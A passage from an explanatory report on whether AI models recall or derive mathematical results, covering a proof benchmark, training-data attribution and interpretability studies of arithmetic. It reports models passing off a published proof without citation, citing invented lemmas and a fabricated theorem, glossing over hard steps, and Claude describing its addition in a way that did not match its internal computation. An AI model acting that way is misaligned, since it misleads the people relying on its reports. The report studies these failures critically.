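Between them, the systems solved seven problems. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) credits ProofCouncil with solving six or seven and ChatGPT with four or five, because some proofs were borderline. ProofCouncil produced nothing for problem 6 because OpenAI's service kept returning errors, although ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that problem on its own. At least four of Momus's calls also appear to have failed in ways that corrupted its run.

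The harness made ProofCouncil only a little more successful than the underlying model alone, at 27 times the cost. ProofCouncil did not solve problem 4, although the attempt cost $951.

### A new problem with a published relative

Problem 2 shows how much a model can draw on published work even when the solution is unpublished. A Möbius band is a strip with its ends joined after a half twist. In 2025 Richard Schwartz published a proof that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide, settling a question open for almost 50 years. For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper with a band of flat triangles, each of which shrinks along its side on the strip's edge and stretches along its other two sides. The task was to prove that √3 is still the limit.

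The published theorem does not cover such bands, so a solver cannot just cite it. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could adapt it fairly quickly, but that someone unfamiliar with it might need years. He wrote in advance that a correct solution unlike the published one would be wildly impressive.

ProofCouncil, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT all solved the problem by translating Schwartz's proof to the new kind of band. Some of the text followed Schwartz's paper line by line and reused its labels B, T, D and H. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness did not cite the paper, and ChatGPT cited it only as background for another part of the proof. The organisers commented that this would have counted as plagiarism in a human submission.

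The translation still took some mathematical work, and the referees were surprised by ProofCouncil's construction for the second half of the proof. But the central idea, which had taken Schwartz about four years of intermittent effort, came from the literature.

In this case we can't tell whether the models recalled the paper or looked it up, because the test allowed them to fetch papers online, but the token counts give a hint. ChatGPT took in about 100,000 tokens while working on problem 2, far more than the question contains, so it may have been reading papers. On problem 6, which concerns weighted trees, it took in fewer than 5,000 tokens and wrote a proof that all three referees found correct and complete. The proof used the same general strategy as the one the problem's contributors had found after four to five months of work, but with so little input, ChatGPT seems unlikely to have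 looked it up.

Contamination is therefore a matter of degree. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao placed it on a spectrum. At one end, the training data contain the solution and the model reproduces it. Towards the other end, the model applies or recombines known results, which can be legitimate research. If a problem is unpublished, a model cannot recall its solution, but it could still recall a closely related problem or every technique that the solution needs.

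### Proofs that differed from the human ones

Problem 3 illustrates how far the systems could get without a closely related solution to copy. It involves nonnegative weights that add up to 1. A coin that lands heads with probability p is tossed for each weight, and the weights whose coins land heads are added up. The task is to find the values of p for which this total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are.

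Simple examples rule out many values. If p lies between 1/2 and 1 and there are two weights of 1/2, the total reaches p only when both coins land heads. That happens with probability p², which is less than p. If p lies between 1/3 and 1/2 and there are three weights of 1/3, at least two coins must land heads. The probability of this is 3p² − 2p³, and

p − (3p² − 2p³) = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p),

which is positive when p is below 1/2, so the probability is again too small. At p = 0.4, for instance, it is 0.352.

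The hard range is p up to 1/3, where the full answer is still unknown. The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Their main idea was to connect it with the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is about how many subsets of a list of numbers sum to at least zero.

ProofCouncil missed this connection and instead proved the inequality for p = 1/k, for any positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The referees considered the second family new and accepted the solution, although it covers different values of p from the human solution. The UCLA harness and ChatGPT both tried to cover every p up to 1/3 using two lemmas that they attributed to published papers. The papers do not appear to contain these lemmas, and the referees found a counterexample to one version, so they rejected both proofs.

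ProofCouncil's best result was on problem 5, which asks whether a certain randomly disturbed heat equation can settle into more than one long-run pattern of behaviour. The problem's contributors had needed four to five weeks to prove that it cannot. ProofCouncil found a different proof, with a stronger intermediate result than theirs, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless. The proof's key estimate uses a published tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, and much of the rest is a classical argument. It counts as a derivation in the sense used here because it combines available methods in a new way.

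Other attempts failed at the steps that the existing literature did not cover. For problem 4, which no system solved, ChatGPT attributed an invented theorem to a paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem. The theorem was practically the statement that ChatGPT had to prove. The referees often saw proofs that explained routine steps in great detail but passed over the hardest step with a phrase about standard arguments.

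In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said that the unsolved problems were not necessarily harder but tended to be further from anything in the literature. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team thought that the systems sometimes lacked one unexpected idea and sometimes had the right approach but could not complete the details. These are impressions from ten problems, but they agree with what happened on problem 2.

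### Later systems

First Proof (2026) tested five systems in October on ten new problems, with human proofs of up to 12 pages. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system. The scores were higher than June's, at lower cost and on problems that allowed longer proofs, though they are not strictly comparable because the problems were different.

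The other three systems did worse. MerLean, which also used GPT-6 Astra, scored four, Anthropic's Siege scored three and Humanize scored none, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Siege submitted only five answers, because wrong ones now lowered the score. Siege ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and Humanize on Kimi K3, which anyone can download, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026).

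Citations had improved but were still a weakness. The referees found them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean could search the web in October, so they may have found help online. Jiang and colleagues, most of them at UCLA, ran the same ten problems through their own system with web access switched off. Their system also used GPT-6 Astra, which was available before First Proof published the solutions on 14 October. A language model graded nine of the system's solutions as correct, one of them produced only after the researchers lifted the time limit. The grader compared the conclusions with the published ones but did not check the proofs, so this result is less certain than First Proof's own scores. If the nine solutions are correct, the system did not need to find papers online for most of these problems, though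 the model could still recall techniques and related results from its training.

Models had solved 99 of the 100 research questions in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* by September, but this test is more lenient than First Proof. A question counts as solved if any of many attempts reaches the known answer, whether or not the model could write a proof that a referee would accept.

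## Tracing answers back to the training data

The models adapted a published proof for First Proof's Möbius band problem, which mathematicians recognized because they knew the paper. It is usually harder to tell when an answer draws on the training data. Researchers with access to the data can count how often the terms of a question occur in it, or search it for passages that match the answer. They can also use influence functions, which estimate how much a particular document raised or lowered the probability of an answer. Much of this research uses smaller models whose training data is public.

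### Frequent and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, studied GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Its training data, the Pile, is a public collection of 800 GB of English text. They counted how often each number occurs there, then gave the model two worked examples and asked it for products such as 23 × 18. Their measure was the performance gap,

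Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%.

Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplication problems right, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common in its training data, the Pile, than when it was among the rarest. It was over 20 points more accurate at multiplying by 24 than by 23, which is rarer. For addition, its accuracy was 88.2% and the gap between common and rare numbers was 16.8 points. Even the rarer numbers occurred millions of times in the Pile, so they argued that a model that had learned to multiply should handle them about equally well.

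Part of the gap may come from the numbers being easier, since 10, 20 and 50 are common in writing but also easy to multiply by. This explanation is weaker for 23 and 24, which are almost the same size. But even if frequency does matter, the reason could be practice with the procedure instead of recall, as with base-7 multiplication. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) found that accuracy on four kinds of task, including GSM8K's word problems, tended to rise with the number of related phrases in the training data, and noted that either practice or recall could explain this. The result is also specific to the models of its time, since Claude Opus 5.5 can multiply even 20-digit numbers, nearly all of which are rare.

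Counting shows only a correlation, so Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, changed how often names appeared in the training data. They trained small models on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The text they drew on mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times. Early in training, the models tended to choose the more frequent name. They then favoured whichever country came first, or whichever came last, and finally learned to choose the larger one if the training text contained enough such comparisons. When the researchers evened out the frequencies, the early preference for frequent names weakened and the models learned the task sooner.

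The same phases appeared in the same order in OLMo 2, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters, though not every task showed all of them. The Allen Institute for AI publishes these models together with their training data. A model can therefore rely on frequency at first and later largely stop. The small models never stopped completely, and they remained more accurate when the right answer was also the more frequent name.

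Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, compared individual steps of OLMo 2's solutions with public training data. They took the model's 20 most likely next tokens at a given point and checked whether their probabilities tracked how often each token comes after the same words in that data. In one test, the model had to count how many times "pitanga" appeared in a list of fruits. It wrote the wrong total after the word "appearing", and its probabilities there closely followed the corpus counts.

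By this measure, habits of local wording were the main influence on up to 67% of the wrong tokens. The model also solved 82.0% of GSM8K's problems but only 25.6% of rarer variants, which had longer numbers, decimals or base-2 arithmetic. Those variants are also harder, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. The correlation does not prove a cause, since a model that learns by predicting the next token will often follow the corpus even when it is right.

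### Likely and unlikely answers

A model's training could also favour answers that are common in text, even when the question has only one correct answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this in *Embers of Autoregression* from how language models learn, and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on pairs of tasks that are about equally hard but differ in how common they are. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

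| Common task | Accuracy | Rare task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | Compute (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Decode a message with each letter shifted by 3 | 76% | Decode one shifted by 2 | 2% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. For x = 328, GPT-4 correctly gave 622.4 with this formula, but answered 457.6 instead of 490.2 with the rare one. It could have recalled some of the temperatures, but recall explains the cipher results less easily, because the messages were ordinary sentences and few of them are likely to exist in coded form. The cipher results look more like procedures the model learned separately for each shift, whereas a person who can shift letters by 1 and by 3 can also shift them by 2.

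The probability of the correct answer also mattered. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the correct decoding was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. One of its wrong answers was "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English but has little to do with the coded message. When it had to count 29 letters, it answered 30, a number that occurs much more often in text.

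A year later, the group repeated part of the work with o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The model did almost equally well on the common and rare tasks, but a difference reappeared when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i". On the acronyms, it scored 100% for first letters and 99.9% for second letters, but it produced far more hidden reasoning for second letters. Its decoding accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

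So training for reasoning weakened the effect but did not remove it. McCoy and colleagues suggested that running Python code might help, since a program's output does not depend on how common the answer is. These effects can cause a model to make mistakes in mathematics because a correct answer may be an unremarkable number that rarely appears in text. They are not evidence that the model has memorised the answers it gets right.

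### Searching for matching passages

A search of the training data can show whether a model's words occur there. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool for the OLMo models that covers 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. Its index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows, so the tool can look up a phrase as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. From each position in a model's answer, it finds the longest passage that also occurs word for word in the corpus. It keeps the longer and more unusual matches and displays up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

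One of the answers they traced was a correct solution to a problem from the 2024 AIME. Jen picks four of the numbers from 1 to 10, and then a lottery draws four. She wins a prize if at least two of her numbers match and the grand prize if all four do. The task is to find the probability that she has won the grand prize, given that she has won something. The tool found the step

10! / (4! × (10 − 4)!) = 210

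word for word in the data from the last stage of training. It gives the number of possible draws. But the problem can be solved without it. There are 90 draws that match exactly two of Jen's numbers, 24 that match three and 1 that matches all four, so the probability is 1/(90 + 24 + 1) = 1/115. The 210 cancels out. The matching passage is a stock calculation that could appear in many solutions, and it does not show where the model got the rest of the argument. Liu and colleagues warn that a match should not be read as the cause of an answer.

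The absence of a match is also weak evidence. The filter that removed test questions from the training data of the open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) misses reworded and translated questions. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when variables in computer code were renamed, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source of longer passages first.

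In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for reworded test problems by meaning. They used a model that converts texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects, and had a language model judge the closest pairs. In the training data of Olmo 3, a later model from the Allen Institute, they found equivalents of 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the equivalents of CodeForces problems and almost none of those for MBPP.

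Those percentages depend on a broad definition. A training text counted if it set the same task or a more general one, or if it supplied the main idea. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a list of lists, which any programming course might include. Few people would call it cheating if a model learned that method from a textbook.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested how such texts affect scores. They trained models further on data in which 4 items in 10,000 were rewordings of questions from MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions for which the models had seen no rewording. Such gains mostly did not carry over to related tests in their experiments. So even if a search finds no duplicates of a question, duplicates of other questions from the same test may have raised the model's chance of solving it.

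### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates how a model's answer would change if one document had counted slightly more in training. Retraining the model with that change would measure the effect directly, but doing so for each of millions of documents would take too much computation. The estimate requires only the finished model and some calculus.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and f(θ) for the logarithm of the probability that it gives to an answer. L(z, θ) is the loss on a document z, which is high when the model gives the document's text a low probability. The influence of z on the answer is

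I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The symbol ∇ is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss on all the training data curves as the parameters change. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the direction in which the document would move the parameters, reduces that movement where it would sharply increase the loss on the training data, and then gives the effect of the resulting shift on the answer's probability. If the document gets a small extra weight ε, the logarithm of that probability changes by about ε × I(z).

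For example, an invented model with a single parameter gives a probability of 20% to 2, the correct slope of the line through (1, 2) and (4, 8). The derivative of f is 2, and H is 4. One document contains the correct formula, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), and the derivative of its loss is −4. Its influence is −2 × (1/4) × (−4) = 2, so giving it extra weight ε = 0.1 raises the probability to 20% × e^0.2 = 24.4%. Another document has the fraction upside down, and the derivative of its loss is 2. Its influence is −1, so the same extra weight lowers the probability to 18.1%.

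For a model with 35 billion parameters, H would have more than 10²¹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues developed a way to do this at Anthropic for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that influence was spread over many passages, which is evidence against the idea that models typically copy their answers from a handful of texts. The most influential passages tended to share words with the question and answer in smaller models, but more often shared a theme with them in larger ones.

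### Which documents influence mathematical answers

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to mathematics in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones. Both models calculated slopes. The smaller one also did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved simple equations.

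For each question, the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. For the smaller model, they found it for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. (They also say they found two mathematical answers, which would be 5% of 40.) For the larger model, they found it for 30% of the factual questions and none of the mathematical ones. Some of the missing material was in the 5 million documents but ranked below the top 500. When they searched part of the collection, they found individual steps for 13 of the 20 two-step sums and a complete answer for one.

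The influential documents for the slope questions often explained how to calculate a slope. For 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model, and all 20 with the larger, the top 100 included a document that gave the method as a formula or computer code. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers differed. This pattern was mostly absent for the factual questions and for a control set of questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning.

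Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned methods from worked examples and explanations instead of retrieving the answers. On the scale from recall to derivation, this is a learned procedure. The finding that the same documents influenced responses to different questions is better evidence for this than the absence of answers from the highly ranked documents. Thousands of texts may state that 3 × 7 = 21, and removing any one of them would hardly affect the model, so none would rank high even if the model had memorised the fact.

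The 5 million documents were also only a sample of the training data, which might have left out the most influential ones. Ruis and colleagues thought this unlikely to reverse their conclusion, because the documents they found were so relevant. They expect models to retrieve an answer when the test question occurs often enough in the data. Their mathematical questions were easy enough for the models to answer reliably, so the result may not extend to olympiad problems.

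Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, applied influence functions to harder problems and a later stage of training. Difficult mathematics problems had the most influence on mathematical answers. When the researchers replaced easy mathematics problems in the training set with hard ones, and hard programming tasks with easy ones, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 10% to 20%. The gain is only about three of the 30 problems, but the experiment tests the influence estimates by training a model on different data.

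### Checking the estimates by retraining

Influence functions often do badly in tests of this kind. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that they performed poorly in most settings. This is partly because H is approximated, and partly because the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of a language model. There may also be no single correct answer to which texts influenced a model's output. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that chance affects a model's starting parameters and the order of its data, so training twice on the same texts can produce different models.

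Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then tested whether influence functions picked out those sentences. High-scoring texts were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern. The slope documents that Ruis and colleagues found are therefore plausible but unproven sources.

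The most direct check on arithmetic comes from Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*. They trained small models on web text and synthetic arithmetic that included multiplying and then adding, but never the reverse order. They then tested the models on problems that required adding first, such as (7 + 45) × 3 = 156. A model with 152 million parameters solved all 200 test problems, so it could combine the operations in an order that was not in its training data.

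Lee and colleagues tracked the influence of training texts through the steps of training instead of estimating it from the finished model. Over 100 steps, their predictions had rank correlations of at least 0.86 with the measured effects of removing texts and retraining, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Over a complete training run of a smaller model, the correlation was about 0.2. The ranking of individual texts also changed almost completely when they retrained with a different random start.

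Removing a whole kind of text had much clearer effects. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems after further training, compared with 148 when the researchers removed the same amount of text at random. It solved 126 without simple facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, and about 144 without descriptions of the same calculations in ordinary sentences. These results support the view that models learn arithmetic from worked methods. However, the worked examples had the same layout as the test, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to set out its answers.

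Outsiders can't trace the answers of the strongest commercial models back to the training data because they don't have access to it. For an open problem, they can at least search the published literature for an earlier solution.

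## What happens inside the network during a calculation

Researchers who have a network's weights can study the calculation itself, even if they can't search its training data. This could show whether a particular answer came from recall or from a procedure.

### Finding features and altering them

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, several thousand long in a medium-sized model, and every layer updates the list. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from one token to another, and a block of neurons then processes the information at each token. A neuron's activity is a single number, which is high for some inputs and low for others. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score for every possible next token, and higher scores mean higher probabilities.

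Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that accompany something recognisable, such as an even number. A feature may be present without affecting the answer, so they also alter it and see whether the answer changes. They can remove it, for instance by setting a neuron to zero, or replace it with activity from a different prompt. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) ran the model on prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activity of one part of the network with its activity on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If that part matters to the calculation, 158 becomes less probable and 38 more probable.

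### A small network that stopped memorising

The clearest example of a switch from recall to a general method comes from a single-layer network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 gives 13 (126 − 113). They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and never gave the network the rule.

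The network learned to turn numbers into angles and add the angles. On an ordinary clock each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. Together they make 480°, which is one full turn and 120°, or 4 o'clock. The network does not store the angles themselves but their sines and cosines, which it combines with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

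For 270° and 210° these give −0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 120°.

The network then gives every possible answer c a score. On the 12-hour clock, the score would be cos(30° × (9 + 7 − c)), which is 1 for the correct answer, 4. The neighbouring answers 3 and 5 score 0.87, so a small error could give one of them the highest score. A second clock, whose hand moves 150° per hour instead of 30°, separates them better, because 4 still scores 1 but 3 and 5 score −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the correct answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other number. The real network used five such clocks. Its predictions became much worse when Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the clocks from the output, and improved when they removed everything except the five clocks.

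In the first 1,400 passes over the training data, the network memorised the pairs it was trained on and did badly on other pairs. Its accuracy on both groups then hardly changed until about 9,400 passes, while the rotation method developed inside it. During this period, removing the five clocks did more and more damage to its answers on the training pairs, so it was increasingly calculating sums that it had already memorised. The memorised answers then faded, and accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

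The network switched only when training included weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, or something similar. The rotation method can produce the same answers as memorised pairs with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes this as a competition between two mechanisms. The theory also predicted that a network could go back to memorising, and experiments confirmed it.

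This complicates the evidence from contamination, because a model may have seen a question in training, and even memorised its answer at some point, but still calculate the answer when asked.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets the switch as a move from rote memorisation to principled understanding. The method is general within its narrow task, but the network developed it over thousands of training passes and applies it in the same way to every sum. In this report's terms, it is a learned procedure, even though no text in the training data described it. Other networks trained on modular addition learn a different method, which *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) calls the "Pizza" algorithm, so the task alone does not determine what a network learns.

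### Rotations in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and some of them use rotations to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% of them right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

In all three models, the activity for a number combines its position on a straight line with its position on four circles. A line and a circle together make a helix, like the thread of a screw. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For the sum 36 + 59, the angles are:

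| Circle repeats every | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

The position on the line shows that the sum is 95 and not 195. The last circle alone can distinguish every number from 0 to 99, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the circle for the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the model uses several circles for accuracy.

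To test whether GPT-J adds using a helix representation of numbers, researchers ran it on one sum and replaced its activity for the first number with the activity from another sum. This raised the score of the other sum's answer by up to 8.34 units. Inserting only the activity that the helix formula predicted for that number raised the score by up to 7.21 units, 86% as much. A standard statistical summary of the activity, with the same number of dimensions, raised it by 6.13. The helix therefore contains most of what the model uses to add.

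They also traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers together at the last token. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But the researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one, so they inferred the trigonometric identities instead of observing them. The helix also explained less of what happens when GPT-J multiplies a number by 1.5, and it had less effect on addition in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

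### A collection of rough rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and two versions of Llama 3, but reached a different conclusion. They argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Each heuristic is a rough rule that favours certain answers.

One neuron in Llama3-8B is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to results with a particular last digit, even results or results in a different range. Together, a few such rules can pick out one number. For 226 − 68, suppose that one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those of numbers ending in 8 and a third those of numbers below 165. Only 158 fits all three rules, although no single rule identifies it.

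About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of these neurons to a recognisable rule. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums that rule applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The model still got many of these sums right because other rules also raised the correct answer's score. When the model made a mistake, it usually had enough relevant rules, but they raised the correct answer's score too little.

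The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 8 responds to one position on the circle that repeats every ten numbers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activity of the most important neurons repeats with the same periods as the helix. The accounts differ mainly on whether these neurons carry out one organised calculation or whether their separate effects simply add up. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says that there is still no unified account of how language models do arithmetic.

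In either case, the model has stored something general that it applies to whichever numbers it is given, rather than the answer to each sum. When Nikankin and colleagues say "memorized", they mean the rules. They also found that the rules developed gradually in Pythia-6.9B, without a sudden switch like the one in Nanda's network. However, the earliest version they examined could already do arithmetic fairly well, and might have passed through a memorising phase before that.

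### Two paths to 95

In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traces how the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The method, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the model's neurons with a larger set of features that are easier to interpret, then graphs how those features affect one another and the answer. The replacement is imperfect, so the researchers check the graph by altering features in the original model.

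The researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One adds something near 36 to something near 60 and produces an estimate near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, which means the sum must end in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The second path contains a stored fact, since the model has memorised the addition table for single digits, as most people have. But the model also uses this table outside explicit arithmetic problems. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active when the model had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the last digit comes from 6 + 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. If it had recalled the date of the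 citation, changing an addition feature should not have altered the last digit in this way.

The model could also use a sum as an intermediate result. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 made 9 a more likely answer, but other features represented the multiplication still to come, and the model answered 27.

### The model's own explanation

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Schools teach addition this way, but the graph for that conversation showed the same two paths as before.

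Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by saying that a model learns the two abilities differently. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while its way of adding emerges from many small adjustments to its weights. The model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it got the answer. The explanation may be closer to recall than the addition was, but it is still correct mathematics, and a reader can use it to check that 36 + 59 is 95.

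The example is limited because Claude gave this explanation after it answered, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. The steps in a chain of thought come before the answer and can change it, as they did when Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal corrupted them. But the steps may leave out a shortcut that the model took within a single step.

A model can also recall an answer and calculate it at the same time. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas and then for Austin, but it also had a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin. When researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento, so the intermediate step affected the answer. An explanation that mentioned only Texas would have been accurate but would have left out the direct connection.

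### Removing the weights used for recitation

If recall and reasoning use different weights, removing one should leave much of the other intact. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tried this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). They used the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 because its training data is public, which let them find passages the model could recite word for word.

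Merullo and colleagues divided the weights of each layer into components and estimated the curvature of the loss for each one, averaged over about 20 million tokens of text. This curvature is closely related to the Hessian that influence functions use. The average is high for a component that many texts rely on, because changing it would make the model worse at predicting all of them, and low for a component that helps to recite one passage, even if it is vital for that passage. They removed the components with low average curvature from three of the 32 layers. They did not have to specify which passages the model should forget, although they used some memorised passages to choose the layers.

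The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept on different kinds of task.

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

One GSM8K problem shows how the edit affected arithmetic. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Before and after the edit, the model wrote the same steps and correctly found 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse. But when adding 20 + 80 + 160, the original model answered 260 and the edited one answered 220. The edited model could still set up the problem but got the final calculation wrong, which a tool such as Wolfram Alpha could have done. Some other pairs of solutions differed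 more.

Merullo and colleagues say that their results do not settle whether the model had memorised its sums. Arithmetic may instead need precise weights that the model uses for little else. A helix for numbers would fit that description, and removing part of it would harm addition even if the model had stored no answers. The model also kept at least two thirds of its accuracy in mathematics after losing nearly all its ability to recite, which suggests that it did not rely on recall alone.

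The results for logic also need some caution, because accuracy on such tests can stay high, or even rise, without sound reasoning. Merullo and colleagues give an example in which the edit appeared to improve the model's reasoning. Asked to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", which is false, the original model answered "True" and the edited one "False". But both models wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as true. The edited model reached the right answer only because it then joined the two parts with "and" instead of "or".

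### How a model decides to call a tool

Several studies from 2026 examine the choice between answering directly and calling a tool. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found that a single verb could change this choice. The open model Qwen3-8B began a tool call when asked to "write" a piece of code, but answered in words when asked to "discuss" the same code. They measured the difference in the model's internal activity between the two requests in each of 300 such pairs, then averaged the results. Adding this average difference to the model's activity during "discuss" requests produced a tool call in every new test, and subtracting it during "write" requests prevented every call.

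The same difference affected calls to web search, a database and email. It was less reliable in long customer-support conversations with many tools, where adding it caused a call in 70% of the turns that would have had none and subtracting it stopped 37% of calls. Gong and colleagues also found that the part of the prompt that shows how to format a tool call made calling the default, while verbs such as "discuss" suppressed calls. They did not test a mathematical tool, but such a default could explain why GPT-4 sent Wolfram pointless requests such as F = m*a.

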